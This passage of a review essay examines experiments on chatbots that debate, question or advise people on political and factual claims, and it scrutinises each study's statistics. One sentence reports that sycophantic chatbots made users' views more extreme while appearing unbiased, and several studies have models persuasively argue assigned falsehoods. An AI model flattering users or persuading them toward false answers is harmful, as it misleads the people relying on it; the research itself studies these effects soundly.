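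Whether the chatbot debated or discussed mattered only when people argued for the other side. In that case, a discussion narrowed the gap in feelings more than a debate did (0.26), and it did better by similar amounts on both kinds of empathy and on support for democratic norms. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a cooperative partner makes people feel safer. They had also predicted that debating would harden people defending their own view, but it didn't.

  

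A student trying out an unfamiliar position may therefore need to start with a gentler practice opponent, one that asks about her argument before attacking it. This is only a guess, because the experiment measured attitudes and didn't grade arguments.

The £1 bonus did not reduce hostility among people arguing for the other side, though they reported more state empathy when the bonus was available (0.28). In the debates, people who could earn the bonus also reported reflecting more critically (0.70). Participants were already earning about $24 an hour, so an extra pound may not have meant much to them.

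### Two weeks later

The most encouraging result for arguing the other side was that people who had done so gained 0.58 points in trait empathy in the two weeks between the sessions. This group showed no reliable gain during either session. People who had argued for their own side gained 0.44 points during the first session and nothing reliable after that. Scores on this questionnaire normally span 28 points, so both gains are about 2% of the scale.

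Zhu and colleagues suggest that this could be a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive after a delay because people forget their reason for dismissing it sooner than they forget the message. Ana might at first dismiss her own worry about late ballots because of the chatbot's polished defence of postal voting. Two weeks later, she might still remember the worry but have forgotten how good the defence was.

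The evidence for this is weak. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they tested four periods (each session, the gap between them and the whole study) for each of two groups. With eight tests, the chance of at least one "reliable" result appearing by chance is up to about one in three. Neither group's empathy changed reliably over the whole study. A third of the participants didn't return, and women and Republicans were more likely to drop out. The comparison with people who had written essays for the other side included only 10 of those writers, so one or two unusual people could change their average. Zhu and colleagues present the finding as a hypothesis for a larger study.

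Both chatbot groups also became less politically intolerant in the first session, but this effect had disappeared by the start of the second. The own-side group's gap in feelings had returned by then too, but the second session's questions were about opponents on a new issue, so we can't tell whether participants still felt warmer towards their opponents on the first one. The change in stance didn't spread to the three issues that a participant hadn't discussed.

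### Explaining your own view to a chatbot

In Zhu and colleagues' study, the people who argued for their own side had an opponent. Enríquez, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, tested a chatbot that only asked people to set out the arguments for their own position. *Beyond argumentation* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. The first, on whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns, compared this chatbot with writing a reflective paragraph, a chatbot that helped people manage their emotions, and a chatbot that corrected their grammar. People with extreme positions moderated their views more after the chatbot's questions than after any of the alternatives.

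Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered a plan with the same topic, platform and groups, plus a fifth group that only waited. It put about 300 people in each group and measured stance on a scale from -5 to +5. The wait was two minutes, the average time the researchers expected the writing or the dialogue to take, so both were far shorter than an argument with GPT-5.1.

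This experiment does compare AI with no AI, because one group wrote a reflective paragraph without a chatbot. In any study of extreme opinions, people at the ends of the scale tend to drift inwards when they answer a second time, because someone who starts at +5 can only stay there or move down. The experiment accounts for this, since the comparison groups would have drifted too and the questioning chatbot moved people further.

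The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter ID. It compared the questioning chatbot only with the grammar-correcting one, so it doesn't compare AI with no AI. Participants with extreme views again moderated them. They also endorsed fewer extreme comments and donated more across party lines. The donations are better evidence than ratings alone because a donation costs something. The effect was largest on abortion, where the two parties had agreed most to begin with. It was concentrated among people who weren't very confident, were easily swayed by political leaders, and had little contact with the other party. A month later, only some of the effects remained, and they had hardly spread to other issues.

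It is surprising that listing reasons for one's own view should soften it. The transcripts suggest that the questions led people to consider other perspectives more, while the quality of their arguments did not explain the change. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reports that the chatbot supplied no outside information, so people must have thought of those perspectives themselves. This is only the first part of dialectical reasoning, because considering an opposing view is easier than answering it.

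How the chatbot reacts to the reasons probably matters a lot. Enríquez and colleagues also describe experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People saw these chatbots as unbiased.

### Pretending to believe the other side

In Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*,

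In an ideological Turing test, 203 students at an American university tried to pass as believers in a position that half of them rejected. The name comes from Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass as a human.

The researchers paired two students who held the same view on an issue, such as a proposed abortion ban, for a debate and secretly had one of them argue the opposite side. Both had 25 minutes to prepare and 25 minutes to argue by anonymous chat. Other students then read the transcript and judged who had argued better and who was pretending. Most of the bonus went to students whom the judges found both convincing and genuine, so to earn it, a pretender had to give the reasons a real supporter would give. In a separate version, students wrote a statement for their own side or the other one without debating anyone.

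The study is useful here because it tests arguing for the other side with human partners, rather than AI opponents. Students could use language models while preparing, but the experiment didn't assign some to use them and others not to, so it doesn't measure the effect of using them.

The table shows how much students who argued for the other side had changed, in standard deviations, right after the activity and two to six weeks later.

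| Task | Warmth towards opponents, straight after | Warmth, weeks later | Stance towards the other side, straight after | Stance, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the other side | +0.45 | -0.15, not reliable | +0.91 | +0.73 |
| Debated for the other side | +0.26 | +0.37 | +0.61 | +0.50 |

Students who argued for their own side changed little, except that the debaters, who had at least heard the opposing case, shifted their stance slightly (0.19). The debaters' immediate change in stance is 0.51 in the paper's summary and 0.61 in its results section, a sizeable effect either way.

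Gamba and colleagues conclude that writing for the other side warms students' feelings briefly and that debating makes the warmth last. The claim about debating is doubtful, because the debates took place in autumn 2023 and the writing sessions a year later, so students weren't randomly assigned to debate or write, and only 52 of them wrote. Among the debaters, students who argued for the other side did not warm reliably more than those who defended their own, either straight after the debate or weeks later. The finding about students' positions is better supported, because sides were assigned at random. In both the debates and the writing, students who argued for the other side changed their positions more straight after the activity than those who defended their own.

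This is the opposite of what happened with GPT-5.1, and it makes it harder to explain that result by saying people gave up when they heard their real view defended. The pretenders' partner also held their real view and argued for it. But that partner was another student, who was probably less polished than GPT-5.1. The pretenders also had 25 minutes to prepare and a reward for sounding genuine, and they had all said beforehand that they were willing to discuss the issue. In the party game, people had to reply on the spot to a provocative opening remark from the chatbot.

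## Reading a debate between two models

Gamba and colleagues had some students read other students' debates and judge who had argued better. In several other experiments, language models did all the arguing and people only judged. Someone who reads a debate has to compare two cases and decide which is stronger, which is part of critical thinking. But unlike students who practise by debating, she doesn't have to find arguments or answer objections.

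Much of this research comes from AI safety. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person or a weaker model judges. They expected a lie to be harder to defend convincingly than to refute, so a judge who knew less than the debaters could pick the right side. If they were correct, ordinary readers should benefit from such debates too.

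### One reader, one claim about supersonic aircraft

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people in five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, planets outside the solar system and the 3D printing of living tissue.

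A participant whose topic was supersonic aircraft first gave her general belief about whether humans had built aircraft that can reliably fly at or above the speed of sound. She then chose between two specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. She also rated her confidence from 0 to 100.

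The researchers wrote the pairs so that a false general belief would make the false specific statement seem more plausible. For example, someone who thinks a type of aircraft doesn't exist has reason to doubt that its flights were banned. Across the experiments, people's specific answers matched their general beliefs 67% of the time. About half the people in each experiment held the true general belief and half the false one, so the researchers could see whether a debate corrected mistakes and whether it led people to abandon correct views.

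Next she read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the specific statements and limited to 100 words per turn. One copy pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a country can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. It had to deny that such aircraft worked, because the researchers required each copy to stay consistent with the general belief that matched its statement. Finally, she chose between the two specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating. The researchers had asked her not to look anything up.

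### Debate compared with one-sided advice

In a separate experiment, people talked to a single copy of the model, a set-up called consultancy. The model argued for one of the two statements over three rounds, and the participant could ask it questions. The researchers assigned it the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others, and it could not concede.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence, before and after |
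|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58, then 68 |
| Questioned one adviser | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 57, then 73 |

Of the people who read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. This gain was statistically significant even after correction for multiple tests. Of the people with an adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so the group did not improve overall. The adviser group also became more confident than the debate group.

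The real improvement is probably smaller than the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% suggests. Guessing would give 50%, so the debate group started below chance, while the adviser group started slightly above it. If people in the debate group had forgotten their first answers and guessed again, that alone would have produced more than half of the rise on average. The group's final score, 53 right out of 92, is not reliably better than guessing, because coin tosses would land at least that far from half about one time in six.

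However, two other groups also read debates and answered on their own before discussing the question with others. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 readers (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) were right after it. That gain of about 10 points is smaller than the headline figure but much more reliable, and these readers started at about the same accuracy as the adviser group. Of the readers who began with the wrong answer, 35% corrected it, and 16% of those who began with the right answer gave it up.

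Readers who held the false general belief had the most room to improve. In the main debate group, the share of them who chose the right specific statement rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half still got it wrong after reading three rounds in which one side had the facts.

The comparison between the two formats has other weaknesses. Carro and colleagues changed the pay during the study, and people who read a debate earned an average of £16.93 an hour, compared with £11.48 for those who questioned an adviser. Better-paid people may have read more carefully. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them. One general statement they classified as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A participant who knew that surgeons don't yet transplant printed hearts or kidneys could reasonably have disagreed, and the researchers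 would have counted her belief as mistaken.

### Talking it over afterwards

One of the additional groups discussed the question in a chat room after reading. Two to four people talked for three to ten minutes while a researcher posted neutral prompts. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A teacher whose class reads a debate and then discusses it could easily mistake this kind of rise in confidence for better understanding.

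Combining people's separate answers seemed to work better. Carro and colleagues sorted readers of the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's majority answer. These majorities were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. The researchers formed the groups afterwards in their analysis, so this is a recount of the same answers, not a separate experiment.

Among people who had read a debate, those who were more confident were still somewhat more likely to be right. Readers who rated their confidence at 75 or higher were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all readers.

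### Does the correction carry over to a related question?

A reader who learns from a debate that supersonic passenger aircraft existed should do better on other questions about them. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who answered one question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. For supersonic aircraft, the second question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

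Before the debate, 50.56% chose the right answer to the first question, and afterwards 58.43% chose the right answer to the second. The paper's summary presents this as evidence that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, but the results don't support that claim, for three reasons.

The before and after figures come from different questions, and the second question may have been easier. Nobody answered it without reading a debate first, so there is no measure of how hard it was on its own.

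The researchers therefore compared the final score with guessing and found that it was not reliably better (*p* = 1.0). A *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. Researchers who run many tests raise it, up to a maximum of 1, because each extra test adds another chance of a fluke. Without that adjustment, 52 right out of 89 gives a *p*-value of about 0.14, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The plausible range for the true score is 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

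Carro and colleagues note that these readers scored about as well as the main debate group, who answered the question they had read about (58.4% and 57.6%), and suggest that the benefit therefore carried over. But with groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The main debate group's score was not clearly better than guessing either, so matching it is weak evidence that any benefit carried over.

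The carry-over may still be real. Testing this would require a second group that answers the new question after reading a debate on an unrelated topic. Each group would need about 600 people for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference. The result matters because no other experiment with readers comes as close to testing whether reading debates builds any lasting understanding.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

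In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people have strong feelings, COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. Participants judged specific claims that researchers had already checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones.

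The 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser each lasted three rounds. GPT-4o served as the debaters and the adviser, and cited reference sources. Participants could question the debaters between rounds, unlike Carro and colleagues' readers. The adviser again argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time.

| Participants | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after one adviser |
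|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |

Overall, people were about 10 points more accurate after a debate than after one-sided advice. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that this advantage was largest among people with mainstream views, at 15.2 points. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which was not statistically reliable. But the debates raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups. The advantage differed because the single adviser misled people with mainstream views more. People in that group abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

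People changed their answers less often after a debate than after advice, but their final answers were more accurate. In the one-to-one persuasion experiments, researchers often treated a bigger change as a bigger success. By that measure, advice would have looked better than debate here.

The same 68 people completed all 896 sessions, each doing several of each kind, so the results may not generalize as well as the number of sessions might suggest. The main result was the same in this study and the newer experiments. Debate raised accuracy by roughly 7 to 10 points across all readers, and one-sided advice did not raise it.

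### A fair test of one-sided advice

The single adviser in these experiments defends a false answer about half the time, so someone who always believed it would be right about half the time. That makes it an odd comparison for debate, because most people who ask a chatbot a factual question get its best attempt at the truth.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants ended up with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the adviser defended the truth and about 37% when it defended a falsehood. Debates led to the right answer 70% of the time. These figures imply that an adviser that was right in more than about 70% of its sessions would have led to the right answer more often than the debates did, as long as people responded to it in the same way.

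A reader who only wants an answer to an ordinary question may do better to ask a reliable chatbot than to read a debate. A debate is more useful when she has reason to doubt the model advising her, because the second model points out weaknesses in its argument that she might miss. When the advising model argued against a participant's correct answer, it persuaded the participant to abandon that answer about half the time.

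### Choosing which personas to read

In those experiments, the researchers decided which arguments people saw, but Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) let readers choose in *Argumentative Experience*. This team, at the University of Texas at Austin, is separate from the one that built LFTutor. Their system uses GPT-4 to create simulated characters with different professions, who take turns discussing a controversial question. A reader considering whether schools should ban TikTok might choose a teacher, a student and an administrator, read one argument from each, and then ask for another round or replace someone.

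The researchers compared this with ArgumentSearch, a search tool that displays passages from web articles for and against a proposal side by side. In a laboratory, 40 university students each explored four topics with one tool and four with the other. The topics included animal testing, universal basic income and abortion. An eye-tracker recorded which arguments the students looked at and for how long. The researchers discarded one student's recordings because they were faulty.

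The first version of the paper, from December 2024, concluded that the debate system reduced confirmation bias more than search did. The latest version, from September 2025, no longer supports that conclusion, although the claim remains in the title. Students spent about 52% of their reading time on opposing arguments with the debate system and 54% with the search tool, after an adjustment for how many personas they had chosen on each side. The difference was not reliable, and students' opinions changed by similarly small amounts with both tools.

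The students' choices may explain why the debates had no advantage. On average, they picked about one more persona who agreed with them than who disagreed. Those who picked more opponents tended to change their views more, though they may have been more open to change from the start. Several students said they had deliberately looked for the other side, and one said, "I'll keep generating a persona until I find one with an opposing view."

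The reading-time figures probably understate this myside bias. The adjustment could make a student who chose four allies and one opponent appear perfectly balanced. The researchers also excluded trials in which a student looked at arguments from only one side, since the search tool always displayed both. These were the most biased trials, so excluding them makes the debate system look better.

Shi and colleagues still draw one positive conclusion. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about their general tendency to favour their own beliefs spent less time on opposing arguments, but this tendency seemed to matter less when they used the debate system. The researchers call this a buffering effect. Its *p*-value was 0.085 for reading time and 0.15 for the number of looks, so it could easily be due to chance, but it would be reasonable to test in a larger study.

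Students said that the search results were more trustworthy but hard work to read. They found the personas easier to read but vague, and said they repeated themselves in later rounds. The researchers had left web sources out of the debate system because finding them made it too slow, so readers could compare the personas' arguments but had no sources to check them against.

### Debates as rap battles

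In *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues*, Mibayashi, Urakawa and colleagues (2026) tried to make debates short enough for people to watch for fun. They had GPT-5.4 mini write rap battles in Japanese on 40 topics from a national school debating championship. Each rapper gets two eight-line verses, and a synthetic voice performs the battle in about a minute and a half.

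In one debate, MC Economic argues that Japan should charge for ambulances to stop people calling them unnecessarily. MC Freedom replies that the poor will suffer. MC Economic then offers discounts and an exemption for real emergencies, and MC Freedom asks who has the right to decide which calls are wasteful. MC Economic qualifies its position much as Ana did when she limited free buses to off-peak hours, but here a model worked out the qualification and the viewers only heard it.

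Six students each watched 20 battles and gave their position before and after each one, giving 120 pairs of answers. The position changed in 63 pairs (52.5%). In 21 of those, the student went from "undecided" to a position. Excluding those 21, 42 of the remaining 99 changed (42%). Full reversals between strong agreement and strong disagreement were rare. Most changes were a step or two, although seven went from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree".

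Six participants are too few to support Mibayashi and colleagues' conclusion that the battles effectively help people form opinions. The 120 answers are not independent, because one student who changes their mind easily could account for 20 of them. Even if all six students had responded the same way, the share of all students who would do so could plausibly be as low as 54%. Each topic also had only three viewers, so the study can't show which debates worked.

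There was no comparison group either, so nobody can tell whether rapping mattered or whether a short list of arguments would have changed as many answers. Some answers would have changed anyway. When Song and colleagues had people chat with a bot that agreed with them, a third still changed position.

The students listed 254 arguments before watching and 247 new ones afterwards, which the researchers describe as nearly doubling the number. But the second question asked what they had learned from the battle, so they could answer by repeating lines they had just heard. They gave this form of debate 4.67 out of 5 for keeping them engaged, which suggests that students will happily watch it. A larger study could test whether they remember the arguments a week later.

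### Movement with and without a right answer

When a reader changes her mind and concludes that the United States did ban supersonic passenger flights, a researcher can score the change as a correction. The researcher can't do that when a viewer moves from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" on ambulance fees. Her answer would be the same whether she had realized for the first time that needless calls delay help for other patients or had liked MC Economic's rhymes.

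Carro and colleagues left questions of value out of their experiments because, they write, such questions could show whether a debate changes people's views but not whether it improves their judgement. They plan a separate study with different measures.

Shi and colleagues studied such questions, and their scoring shows how hard it is to judge reasoning from a change in position. Their formula gives a positive score when readers move away from their first position and a negative score when they move further in the same direction. Suppose a student mildly opposes animal testing, reads the best case for it, finds it weak, and ends up strongly opposed. She has weighed the other side, as a debate should lead her to do, but the formula counts her as more biased. As with an unchanged stance, we would need to know her reasons to judge whether she reasoned well.

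That study also combined different kinds of topics. Whether violent video games contribute to youth violence is mainly a question of evidence, even if the evidence is hard to interpret, while whether abortion should be legal depends far more on values. An average across the two therefore mixes changes of opinion that evidence could justify with changes on a question that evidence can't settle.

Researchers can still score parts of a debate about values. Ambulance fees raise at least two factual questions, namely how many needless calls a fee would prevent and how many seriously ill people it would stop from calling. Researchers could ask viewers these questions before and after the debate and compare their answers with the evidence.

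Viewers would still have to decide for themselves how many needless calls would justify one sick person's hesitation.

The distinction also affects whether to stage a debate at all. Giving both sides equal space is fair on a question such as whether to charge for ambulances. Shi and colleagues warn that on settled matters, such as whether the Earth is flat, it can mislead readers by making a baseless claim seem credible. Claude's debates did mislead some readers, as about one in six of those who started with the right answer gave it up after reading a well-written case for the wrong one.
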